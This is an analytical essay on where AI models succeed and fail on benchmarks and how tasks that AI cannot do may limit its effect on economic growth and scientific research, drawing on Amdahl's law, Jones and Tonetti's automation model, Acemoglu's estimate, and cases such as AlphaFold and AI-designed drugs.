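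AI models succeed at some kinds of projects that a computer cannot check, and often fail at some that it can. They do best at making sound effects, logos, advertisements and reports, and at finding data. They struggle when many files have to agree, as in a 3D model of a house that must look right from every side, and Welingelichte Kringen reports that programming jobs often fail too. Yet Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of SWE-Bench Pro V2, a set of software problems. No program can reliably grade a logo, but models can learn a lot about logos by imitating the huge number that people have made. Checkable rewards seem to explain where AI has recently improved fastest better than they explain what it is good at.

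On these projects, models' success rate stays flat or rises slightly as the work takes people longer. In July, models still could not transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly, but they finished some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. The Center for AI Safety therefore does not calculate a time horizon for the index. METR's trend cannot be applied to freelance work based only on how many hours a job takes.

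Even a score of 100% would leave much remote work undone, because the index covers only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. It also excludes work with direct client contact, such as tutoring, and work whose results take a long time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that the index's projects are too self-contained for high scores to imply the automation of whole professions.

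Epoch AI tested models on its own office work, where they have to gather context as an employee would. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra earned 65% of the available credit on tasks such as graphic design and planning research. Partial credit can be misleading, because a research plan that is two-thirds right may still be useless. Hong found that even newer models fell short of the standard for an employee.

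### Computers and robots

Much office work involves clicking through ordinary software, so a model that can do this can attempt many jobs without special tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests this skill, at about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes per task. Fable 5.2 scored 89.3% on a later version of the test, so its score is not directly comparable.

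Physical work has long been the clearest example of AI's unevenness. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution had refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent, so skills that feel effortless to people can be extremely complicated. Another reason for the gap is that language models had an enormous supply of text to learn from, while no comparable record exists of what hands do and feel.

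The RoboDojo results seriously challenge the idea that this gap will last. The test includes 42 simulated tasks in which a model controls a two-armed robot using only camera images. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports scores of 64.9% for Fable 5.2 and 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra. thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 also beat most AI systems built specifically to control robots and improved even on robotics tasks it had never explicitly trained on.

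If that is accurate, skills learned elsewhere are carrying over to robotics. But a system "never explicitly trained on" these tasks could still have trained on similar ones. The scores also come from a simulation, and a robot that fails a third of its tasks there is far from ready to replace a plumber.

### Tests of generality

*A Definition of AGI* measures generality with ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total score, drawn from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a well-tested account of human intelligence. GPT-5 scored 57% overall, with full marks for mathematics and none for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, so its score is weak evidence about current models, but it shows how a total can hide a missing ability. A model with full marks for the other nine abilities would score 90% and still be unable to retain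 what it learned from one day to the next.

ARC-AGI-3 instead tests how well a model handles unfamiliar tasks. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the highest score by a leading model was 0.5%.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports two September scores for the model, each from a different harness, the software that connects a model to the test. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which treats all companies' models alike, and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context. The higher score may be closer to how people use the product, but the lower one is the fair comparison with other models, and it is still a huge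 improvement in six months.

OpenAI quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize as saying that Astra, using the company's features, needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. According to MindStudio, a company that sells tools for building AI agents, ARC Prize considers the result a step change in interactive reasoning but warns that a near-perfect score does not prove general intelligence. The games are new to the model, but they are short, take place on a screen and have a definite way to win. They don't test whether a model can judge a shop's business plan or learn a job over several months.

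François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, has suggested a more demanding standard. He argues that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

### Many services or one general model

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler argued that AI could eventually do everything people expect of AGI without a single general agent. He observed that customers want particular jobs done, such as translating a document or designing an engine part, within a limited time and budget. A system that does such a job needs no goals beyond it. Drexler calls these systems services.

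Building AI consists of narrow jobs such as collecting data, proposing designs and testing them. As AI takes over these jobs, developing a new service gets faster and cheaper. When someone needs a job done that no existing service can do, the development services build one that can. The collection of services can therefore extend to any task, though no single service is general. For large projects, some services propose plans, others criticise them, and people choose among them. A general agent would then have few abilities that the collection lacked.

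Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that a system that acts for itself can learn faster than one that waits for instructions, because it can choose which information to gather. Companies also have a reason to prefer such a system, since it doesn't have to wait for people to approve each step.

Others reply to Drexler that specialised systems lose to general ones because tasks have so much in common. They often cite *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that general methods exploiting growing computing power eventually beat those relying on human expertise. An Anthropic employee quoted by thezvi predicts that robotics will "fall to the bitter lesson too". However, Sutton's essay compares ways of building AI, and a general method can produce a specialised system, such as the best chess and Go programs, which taught themselves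 by playing millions of games and can do nothing else.

So far, broad models have replaced specialised systems for much language work, and RoboDojo suggests that they may do the same in parts of robotics. Specialised systems still lead where the data are unlike text, as AlphaFold does with protein structures. Adapting a broad model to one field also improves its performance there. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that a version of OpenAI's newest model set up for lawyers scored higher on legal assignments than the standard version.

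Drexler's description of how AI would organise work has proved more accurate than the idea that each service would need its own specialised model. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.2 wrote a simple operating system in eight days by splitting the job among more than 1,000 copies of itself. Each copy had a bounded task, much like one of Drexler's services, but they all used the same broad model.

The quality of that model matters a lot. DoNews reports that 1,000 Fable 5.2 agents took about 30 hours to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. A thousand agents running the weaker Claude Opus 5.5 finished 26% in 18 hours and 27% in 30, then made no further progress. Adding more weak services does not necessarily make up for the lack of a strong model, even when a computer can check every step.

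### How long AI could advance without becoming general

If broad models keep improving at everything, they may soon be general. Exponential progress without general intelligence would then be only a brief phase, and it would make little sense to plan for exponential growth that never produces AGI. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* cites a Google DeepMind scale that classes current systems as "emerging" AGI. The next level, "competent", requires matching the median skilled human on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, said in early 2026 that AGI could arrive in five years.

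METR's trend supports this objection. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about one working week doubled every four months, it would reach 64 working weeks in two years, more than a year of work. People who spend a year on a software project rely heavily on what they learn along the way. A model with a horizon that long would need the same ability, which is one of the main ones AI now lacks, or a substitute such as very good notes. Without either, the growth would stall before then.

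But AI could also become superhuman at year-long software projects and remain poor at work with slow or subjective feedback. It would then still fall short of AGI, possibly for many years. The November upgrade is consistent with either outcome, since everything improved, but office work only slightly.

Several results would support the view that the phase will be short. AI scores on new tests that are easy for people would start well above zero, whereas on ARC-AGI-3 they started near zero. A model would improve at a whole field, such as architecture, that its developer had left out of its reinforcement learning. A model working in an office like Epoch's would do the job clearly better in its third month than in its first week, without retraining.

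The view that progress carries over between kinds of tasks would look wrong if the length of software tasks that models can complete kept doubling until the end of 2028 while models still failed at building plans, dealing with clients and learning on the job. If developers narrowed that gap by training models on each of those tasks separately, this would be only weak evidence for the view, because every new kind of work would then need its own data and years of effort.

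## Why tasks that AI cannot do limit its effect on growth

As long as AI is much better at some tasks than at others, people have to do the rest, and their part can hold up the whole. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl worked out this limit for computers that split a job among many processors. If a share p of the work becomes k times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

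1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Suppose AI makes 90% of an architect's work ten times faster. A project that used to take 100 hours now takes 10 hours for the part AI can't help with and 9 hours for everything else. The total is 19 hours, so the architect works 5.3 times as fast.

Exponential improvement does not remove the limit. If AI's speed on that 90% doubles every year, the architect works 1.8 times as fast after one year, 4.7 times after three and 9.9 times after ten, but never reaches ten times, because AI cannot do the remaining 10 hours of work. If AI took over half of those hours, the limit would rise from 10 to 20 times the original speed. Once AI is fast, extending it to new tasks therefore helps more than making it faster at the tasks it already does.

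Economists use the term "weak links" for tasks that hold back the rest. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, yet its user is not 100 million times as productive. The computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, apply the same idea to whole economies, where growth may depend less on what people do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

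### How easily one task makes up for another

Amdahl's law assumes that a job always needs the same steps in the same proportions, but an economy is more flexible. If design becomes cheap and bricklaying stays expensive, a builder can order prefabricated walls. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this flexibility. When one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, firms use about σ% more of it relative to the other. If σ is below 1, relative use rises by a smaller percentage than the relative price falls, so the cheaper input's share of their spending shrinks.

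Economists usually describe such an economy with this production function:

Y = (aX^r + bN^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is total output, X is the amount of work done on tasks that AI takes over, N is all other work, and a and b are weights. When σ is below 1, r is negative, so X^r shrinks as X grows.

The function shows what happens if AI makes X unlimited while N stays the same. In a competitive economy, the share of all costs that goes to the tasks in X is

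s = a(X/Y)^r

and the rest, 1 − s, equals b(N/Y)^r. As X grows without limit, X^r falls to zero, which leaves (new output)^r = bN^r. Dividing both sides by Y^r gives

(new output / Y)^r = 1 − s

and therefore

new output / Y = (1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

Output stays finite even though AI does an unlimited amount of some of the work. The table shows by how much output would multiply.

| Cost share of the unlimited tasks | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
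|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 2.7 | 10 | 1000 |

Software accounts for about 2% of US output, so unlimited free software would raise output by only about 2% if the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) were 0.5. Work that a person could do remotely on a computer might account for half of all wages, or about a third of output. An unlimited supply of that work would raise output by 50% at σ = 0.5 and by about 19% at σ = 0.3. If σ reached 1, an unlimited supply of even one task would make output unlimited.

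Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, offer two pieces of evidence that σ is well below 1. First, the share of income that goes to computers in US private business rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%, even as computing power grew enormously. In the function, an input's share falls as it gets cheaper if σ is below 1. Second, a review of many studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital gives a value of 0.3, and two recent studies give 0.4–0.5 and 0.5–0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these values as upper limits on σ, because firms can also replace labour by handing whole tasks to machines, which is not part of σ. They use 0.3, but the estimates do not rule out 0.5, and the table shows how much the results would change with that value.

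The formula also keeps the amount of other work fixed, which makes the gains look small. Suppose AI took over all computer work, and everyone who used to do it moved to manual jobs and did them as well as the people already there. Manual labour would double, and at σ = 0.3 output would rise by about 48% instead of 19%. A lawyer needs years to become a good electrician, so 19% is probably closer for the first decade, and 48% is more relevant to later decades.

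Even a 19% gain, spread over ten years, would add about 1.7 percentage points to annual growth, nearly doubling the American average of about 2%. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), written by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, predicts that changes of this size will take a few decades. It also suggests that better health could matter more to people than the effect on total output.

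### Seventy years of automation

To find out how much automation has contributed to past growth, Jones and Tonetti model the economy as a long list of tasks, each done either by people or by machines. They focus on total factor productivity (TFP), or output per unit of labour and capital combined. A firm automates a task when a machine becomes the cheaper way to do it. At that moment the machine and the worker cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The benefit comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people. In the model,

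TFP growth = baseline growth + (capital's share of income) × (how much faster machines improve than people)

Baseline growth covers people's own improvement at their tasks and anything else that raises productivity everywhere. Between 1950 and 2023, TFP in US private business grew by 1.2% a year. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Capital received 35% of income on average, so machines' faster improvement contributed about 1.3 percentage points a year (35% of 3.6), slightly more than all of TFP growth. This leaves baseline growth of about −0.1% a year.

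They then calculate what would have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. Those tasks would have become so cheap that by 2023 capital's share of income would have fallen to almost zero, instead of the actual 42%, and further improvements in machines would have added almost nothing. The economy would have lost at least 87% of its TFP growth. As with the architect, most of the gain came from using machines for more tasks.

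The 87% depends on how many tasks firms automated each year. Nobody recorded this, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate it. They asked it to list at least 100 essential tasks in each sector that people could in principle do and that existed both in 1950 and today, then estimate at ten-year intervals how far firms had automated each one. By these estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. The share left to people fell from 67% to 19%, or about 1.7% a year. That remaining fifth of the tasks still accounted for 58% of all income, as one would expect of weak links.

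Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic", and it is the weakest part of the study. If the true pace of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the 3.6-point gap between machines and people could be as small as 0.1 points, and most of the evidence for automation's large role would disappear. They have not yet repeated the queries to see how much the answers vary. The result also depends on σ. The lost share is 57% at σ = 0.1 and 134% at σ = 0.5. The 134% figure means that productivity would have fallen without further automation. At a February 2026 talk, summarised by Balsinde (2026) in *Past Automation and Future AI*, their answer was "around half".

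### From the past to the future

Jones and Tonetti use these measurements to simulate the future. In the simulation, new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. Machines also take over some of the research. Each round of automation therefore helps bring about the next, but the tasks that people still do slow this process.

The model has a slower and a faster version. In the slower version, machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in private business since 1950. Economic growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than without the acceleration. In the faster version, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in computer manufacturing, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears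 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060.

Infinite income is a sign that the model leaves out limits such as energy and land. The date it gives also needs caution, because the faster simulation starts around 2020 with growth already at 4.2%, about twice the actual US rate. That simulation's more useful result is that an explosion takes about 40 years even after the whole economy begins to automate as fast as the computer industry.

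Growth explodes only if machines eventually take over every task. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth falls in the long run to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. In the slower version, nobody could tell from GDP for about 75 years whether growth would explode or fall.

Jones and Tonetti are still revising the study. They used σ = 0.5 in slides from January 2026 and 0.3 in the March version described here. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a critical blog post from July, discusses a newer version with σ = 0.2. The slower forecast has changed little. An earlier draft had output 19% higher by 2060, compared with 13% in the March version, and Jones's slides from May showed growth rising to 3.0%. The faster forecast has changed more and now reaches 13% growth, in 2040 according to Bayesian Investor. The slower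 forecast is stable largely because Jones and Tonetti fit it to past growth, so its stability is little evidence of whether AI will follow the past.

### Tasks affected times cost saved

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu made a simpler estimate in 2024. When AI makes part of the economy's work a little cheaper, TFP rises by about

(share of the economy's tasks affected) × (average cost saving on them)

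If 10% of the work costs a fifth less, TFP rises by about 2%. σ makes almost no difference for small savings like these, but it matters when some tasks become so cheap that the others make up most of the total cost.

Acemoglu took about 20% of tasks to be open to AI and assumed that firms would find it worth automating about 23% of those within ten years. That leaves 4.6% of all tasks. He put the saving on labour at about 27%, and since labour makes up a little over half of the cost, the total saving was about 15%. The result is

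4.6% × 15% ≈ 0.7%

over ten years, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year.

Using Acemoglu's method with different inputs, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated that AI would add about 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth, roughly ten times his figure. They read the research as showing that AI can help with far more tasks, and they expect cheaper computing to make more of those tasks worth automating. Modest disagreements about the inputs are enough to produce this gap because the method multiplies four numbers: the share of tasks open to AI, the share of those worth automating, the saving on labour, and labour's share of costs. If each were 1.8 times as large, the result would be more than ten times as large (1.8^4 ≈ 10.5).

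Acemoglu's estimate of the share of tasks now looks too low, at least for what AI can do. He relied on studies of models from 2023 and earlier, before AI agents could complete whole freelance projects. His estimate of cost savings is harder to judge, because a firm that gets a report from AI in minutes may still spend hours checking it. Neither estimate counts new products or faster research, which could matter more than cheaper versions of existing work.

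### When computing power sets the pace

In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines improve with a general stock of ideas, which has grown slowly for decades. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) instead links automation to the computing power available for AI. Investment pays for chips and better algorithms. More computing power for training allows AI to do a larger share of tasks, and more computing power for running the trained models allows it to do more work on each task. Output rises, and part of it funds further investment.

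GATE still has weak links, but users choose how strong they are. Users can also choose whether displaced workers move to the remaining tasks or leave the workforce, and can add a resource in fixed supply, such as land. AI chip capacity has been growing by a factor of 3.3 a year, so if each large increase in computing power automates another sizeable share of work, machines can take over tasks far faster than 1.7% a year.

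Nobody has measured how much computing power it takes to automate a given share of the economy, least of all the last few tasks. GATE uses a simple rule that treats all labour tasks alike, so managing a building site counts as the same kind of task as drafting a contract. It leaves out shortages of training data. It also assumes that a single planner makes the best possible investments for society, which favours fast growth, but it excludes productivity gains unrelated to AI, which favours slower growth. GATE is most useful for finding out which assumptions would produce very fast growth, but it provides little evidence that those assumptions are true.

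Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, questions whether every task is a weak link. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), he distinguishes bottleneck work, which growth requires, from supplementary work. A task is a bottleneck if output cannot grow without limit unless the amount of that task, or the value of doing slightly more of it, also grows without limit (exact definition restated in Bara, 2025, *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*). Generating energy is probably a bottleneck. Live theatre probably is not, because the economy could keep growing with the same number of plays.

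Restrepo assumes that AGI can do all economically valuable work if it has enough computing power. As computing power expands, machines take over all the bottleneck work and growth no longer depends on human labour. People may keep some supplementary work because automating it is not worth the computing power. Wages approach the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work, and labour's share of total income falls towards zero. Fortune (2026) reports that he thinks much of the work people do now may be unnecessary for growth and may never be automated.

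This describes the world after AGI and gives no date for it. But the distinction also applies before AGI, because tasks that AI cannot do will slow growth only if growth depends on them. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may do for decades include rewiring a renovated building, looking after a confused dementia patient at night and playing professional sport. An economy that is building many data centres and factories needs a lot of wiring, but it can grow without more professional sport.

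Whether a task is a bottleneck depends partly on what people want. Factories can expand without care for dementia patients, but if people in a rich country want good care much more than additional goods, a shortage of carers limits how much better off they become.

Bara changes Restrepo's assumption that enough computing power can automate everything. If some essential physical task always needs people, workers' share of income stays above zero. In Bara's numerical example, physical work takes ten million times as much computing power to automate as cognitive work. Machines take over the cognitive work in about 11.5 years and the physical work in about 92.

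The 80-year gap depends mostly on Bara's assumption that computing power grows by 22% a year. At the recent growth rate of AI chip capacity, the same example gives about two years for cognitive work and 15 for physical work. That would require chip capacity to grow a hundred-million-fold in 15 years, which is hard to imagine. Bara's factor of ten million is also a rough guess, and Fable 5.2's results with simulated robots suggest that the gap between cognitive and physical work may be narrower than it looked in 2025.

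### Ways around a bottleneck

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) criticises Jones and Tonetti for treating new ideas as if they improved every task at once. When one task limits the rest, its price rises, and companies have a strong reason to improve that task in particular. If there are too few electricians, for example, somebody will try to design wiring that needs fewer of them.

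The incentive to automate expensive tasks does not guarantee success. Nursing and teaching have been expensive for decades and still need almost as many people as before. Self-driving cars have also been slow to develop. Jones points out that a famous robot race showed that cars could drive themselves in 2005, more than 20 years ago, and that whoever perfected them stood to earn a fortune. To speed up growth, AI would have to make such problems easier to solve as well as more profitable.

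Coey also suggests treating AI as a digital workforce. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the number of people grows by 1% a year and they hardly get better at their tasks. A company can copy a trained AI worker as often as its chips allow, so the supply of such workers could grow much faster. This would help with tasks that AI can do entirely, but not with the remaining human tasks unless AI also made people better at those. The model excludes that possibility because either a person or a machine does each task, whereas many people now work with AI on the same task. If an electrician with an AI assistant finds faults twice as fast, that task limits growth less, even though a person still does it.

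Firms can also reorganise the work around the bottleneck. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) studies jobs made up of a sequence of steps, where AI can carry out several neighbouring steps as one chain. Their model implies that small improvements in AI can raise productivity in uneven jumps.

Suppose a job has five steps that each take a person an hour, and a person needs half an hour to check each unbroken chain of AI work. If AI can do every step but the middle one, there are two chains to check and one step to do by hand, so the job takes two hours. If AI then learns the middle step, there is only one chain to check and the job takes half an hour. Automating the first four steps makes the job 2.5 times as fast, and automating the fifth quadruples that speed. A firm might therefore give AI a step that a person does slightly better, to avoid breaking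 the chain. Productivity could stay disappointing for years and then rise quickly, though only in jobs where AI can eventually do the step that breaks the chain.

σ may be higher over decades than over a few years, because firms need time to redesign products and customers need time to change their habits. Cheap video calls, for example, eventually replaced some business travel. At σ = 0.5 instead of 0.3, unlimited AI in a third of the economy would add 50% to output instead of 19%. But part of this long-run flexibility comes from machines taking over new tasks, which Jones and Tonetti already count separately as automation, so raising σ to allow for it would count it twice. The remaining flexibility might justify a somewhat higher σ, but hardly a value of 1, since the income share of computers has fallen over 25 years, which gave firms plenty of time to adapt.

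### The pace at which tasks pass to machines

Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the industry, so they contain almost nothing about modern language models. Their slower forecast therefore relies on the pace of automation by earlier technologies such as combine harvesters, industrial robots and office computers. Bayesian Investor argues that AI has broken with this history because what it learns in one task now carries over to others. Bayesian Investor predicts that machines will outperform people at any task needed for growth by about 2030, and expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. On this view, σ would then be unimportant because tasks done by people would no longer hold back the rest.

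The two positions can be compared in Jones and Tonetti's own model. They summarise its feedback in a single number:

Φ ≈ (0.5% + x/(1 − σ)) / 3%

Here x is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, 0.5% is the rate at which people improve at their tasks, and 3% is the growth rate of total output. If Φ is above 1, growth eventually explodes unless some tasks stay human forever. When σ = 0.3, Φ is just under 1 if x is 1.7% and about 2 if x is 4%, the computer industry's figure.

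Setting Φ to 1 gives a threshold for x of 2.5% × (1 − σ). The threshold is 2% at σ = 0.2, 1.25% at σ = 0.5, and 1.75% at σ = 0.3, which is almost exactly the pace that ChatGPT estimated for the past. In this model, growth in the very distant future depends on a difference in x much smaller than the measurement error, so both camps could accept the same σ and still disagree completely about where growth ends up.

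The pace also determines when large effects arrive. The share of tasks left to people halves every 41 years at the historical pace of 1.7% a year, and every 17 years at the computer industry's 4%. For the share to fall from 19% in 2023 to 1% in 2030, roughly as Bayesian Investor expects, the pace would have to average about 42% a year, which is 25 times the historical pace and ten times the computer industry's. The share would then halve every 20 months.

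The pace of automation, x, explains more of the disagreement between the camps than σ does. While people still do essential work, σ determines how much a given amount of automation is worth, and plausible values of σ change that amount several-fold. But plausible values of x range from the pace of the past 70 years to one that would end most human work within a decade. Rapid growth in time horizons makes a faster pace more likely, especially for computer work. It does not establish a pace of 42% a year, because time horizons mostly measure the length of software tasks AI can do, while x depends on how many kinds of work AI takes over. To automate physical work, companies would also have to build robots.

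Income shares could provide an early sign of whether AI is spreading to new tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines earn a smaller share of income when they get better at their old tasks and a larger share when they take over new ones. If spending on AI keeps rising as a share of GDP while the cost of a given capability falls five- to tenfold a year, AI is probably spreading to new work faster than it is making old work cheap. The revenue of the leading AI companies has roughly tripled each year, which fits this pattern. But that revenue started very small, and the income share of computers also rose for several years in the 1990s before it fell.

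## How AI speeds up scientific research

Acemoglu's low estimate of AI's effect on growth leaves out the gains from faster research. That is a large omission, because a new drug or a better battery can be worth far more than doing existing work more cheaply. But research, like any other job, is a series of tasks, and AI is much better at some than at others.

| Step | How AI helps | What can still hold it up |
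|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Finds earlier work, suggests problems | Knowing which answers would matter |
| Searching for candidates | Predicts which molecules, materials or proofs are promising | Too little data to learn from |
| Testing | Checks formal proofs, runs some laboratory equipment | Cells, patients and weather take their own time |
| Interpreting | Analyses data, drafts explanations | Experts still have to understand the result |
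| Persuading others | Writes papers quickly | Reviewers and regulators have limited time |

AI has sped up the search for candidates more than any other part of research. The way to tell whether a whole field is moving faster is to look at its final output, such as forecasts people can use or drugs doctors can prescribe.

### Why ideas get harder to find

The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split economic growth into two parts:

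growth = research productivity × number of researchers

Doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Across the US economy, research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, but research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years. As a result, growth has slowed by almost half (41/23 ≈ 1.8).

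At that rate, AI that doubled the speed of every step of research would make up for 13 years of decline. If it doubled the speed of a single step that takes a fifth of researchers' time, research as a whole would speed up by only 11%, by Amdahl's law, which would make up for two years.

Researchers can combine every new idea with all the old ones, so it is odd that ideas should get harder to find. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) describes a long tradition in economics of treating innovation as combining existing ideas. Joseph Schumpeter wrote of "new combinations" in 1934, and in 1998 Martin Weitzman compared ideas to plants that a grower can cross to make new varieties. Thomas Edison, for example, thought of lighting homes with electricity by combining the idea of his light bulb with that of the existing network of gas pipes. A hundred ideas make 4,950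 pairs and a thousand make 499,500, so researchers will not run out of combinations.

The trouble is that nearly all combinations are useless. In *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2023), Charles Jones works out how the best of many random candidates improves as researchers try more of them. Suppose the chance that a candidate is better than x is e^(−x). Among N candidates, about N × e^(−x) are better than x, and the best one lies roughly where that number is 1:

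x = ln N

Testing ten times as many candidates improves the best one by 2.3, whether researchers go from ten to a hundred or from a million to ten million. If the number tested grows by the same percentage each year, the best candidate improves by the same amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage. The best candidate keeps improving exponentially only if the number of candidates grows faster than exponentially, as it does when researchers can try every combination of a growing stock of ideas.

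AI helps by predicting which candidates are worth testing. If one molecule in 1,000 works, a laboratory that tests at random needs about 1,000 tests to find one. If a model produces a shortlist on which one in 50 works, the laboratory needs about 50. The model learns from earlier results, so it helps most where researchers have already collected a lot of data.

### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. To find the shape by experiment, researchers grow crystals of the protein and fire X-rays at them, or freeze the protein and photograph it with an electron microscope. Each protein can take months or years. After about 50 years of such work, the public archive held fewer than 200,000 structures.

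AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind presented in 2020, learned from an archive of known protein structures and from related proteins in other species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a matching mutation in the other, so pairs of amino acids that have changed together are a clue to the shape.

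DeepMind has published predicted structures for over 200 million proteins. *AI and the Opportunity for Shared Prosperity* (2024) credits these predictions with saving hundreds of millions of years of research time. That figure makes sense only if researchers would otherwise have determined all 200 million structures experimentally, which they would not have done. Hardly anyone is interested in most of these proteins. The benefit comes from the few structures that biologists need and can now look up in seconds.

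Hill and Stein's 2026 study, summarised by Bazzichi and colleagues, found that basic research increased on proteins with no known structure before AlphaFold, compared with proteins that had one. The Innovation Growth Lab found in 2025 that researchers who used AlphaFold later deposited over 40% more new experimental structures, and that clinical articles were about twice as likely to cite their work. AlphaFold users may have been more productive to begin with, but the result suggests that the predictions helped experiments rather than simply replacing them.

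The effect on medicines is harder to see. Ren and colleagues (2023) used an AlphaFold structure to find a molecule that binds to CDK20, a protein linked to liver cancer, within 30 days and after making only seven compounds. That is very fast, but a molecule that binds to a target is still a long way from a medicine. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) lists what remains after the structure is known, including toxicity, solubility, clinical trials and regulatory approval. It also reports that John Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold, has warned that it has not made drug design straightforward. AlphaFold sped up structural biology, whose final output is structures, but a structure is an early step in drug development, and that is the step AlphaFold has sped up.

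### Drugs in clinical trials

The best-known drug designed with AI is rentosertib, which Insilico Medicine developed for a disease that scars the lungs. The company says it went from choosing a target to having a candidate ready for safety studies in 18 months. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, published in 2025, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres with a placebo. The result is promising, but each group had fewer than 20 patients.

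Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, found that between 80% and 90% of AI-discovered drugs passed phase I, which mainly tests safety, compared with about half of ordinary candidates. In phase II, which tests whether the drug works, about 40% succeeded. This is close to the usual rate, but the phase II sample was only ten drugs.

The trade association BIO has estimated a drug candidate's usual chance of passing each stage: 52% for phase I, 29% for phase II, 58% for phase III and 91% for approval. Multiplied together, these give a candidate a 7.9% chance of reaching patients. If the phase I rate rose to 87% and the others stayed the same, that chance would be 13%, and a company would get five approved drugs from the number of candidates that now yields three.

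AI speeds up drug development as a whole less than it speeds up the search for a candidate. Trials and approval take about 10.5 years on average, according to BIO. If finding a candidate normally takes four years and AI cuts that to a year and a half, the total falls from 14.5 years to 12, or by 17%. Most of the time is spent recruiting patients and waiting to see how they do. To change the field as a whole, AI would have to choose much better targets, so that fewer drugs fail in phase II.

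According to studies that Bazzichi and colleagues review, AI has helped most with moderately novel drugs, and in companies that know the field well enough to weed out AI's false positives.

### New materials

In materials science, AI has proposed many candidate materials, but few are in use. In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had found 2.2 million new crystal structures, about 380,000 of which it expected to be stable. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), two materials chemists, examined the list and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known materials or combined rare radioactive elements, which made them impractical.

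The A-Lab in Berkeley, a related project, tried to automate the testing too. Its robots mix and heat powders, directed by an AI system, and it reported making 41 new compounds in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues (2024) reanalysed its measurements and concluded that it had made no new materials. In many cases the system had apparently mistaken a known compound, whose atoms are arranged in a disordered way, for a new, ordered one, and faster testing is of little use when the results are misinterpreted like this.

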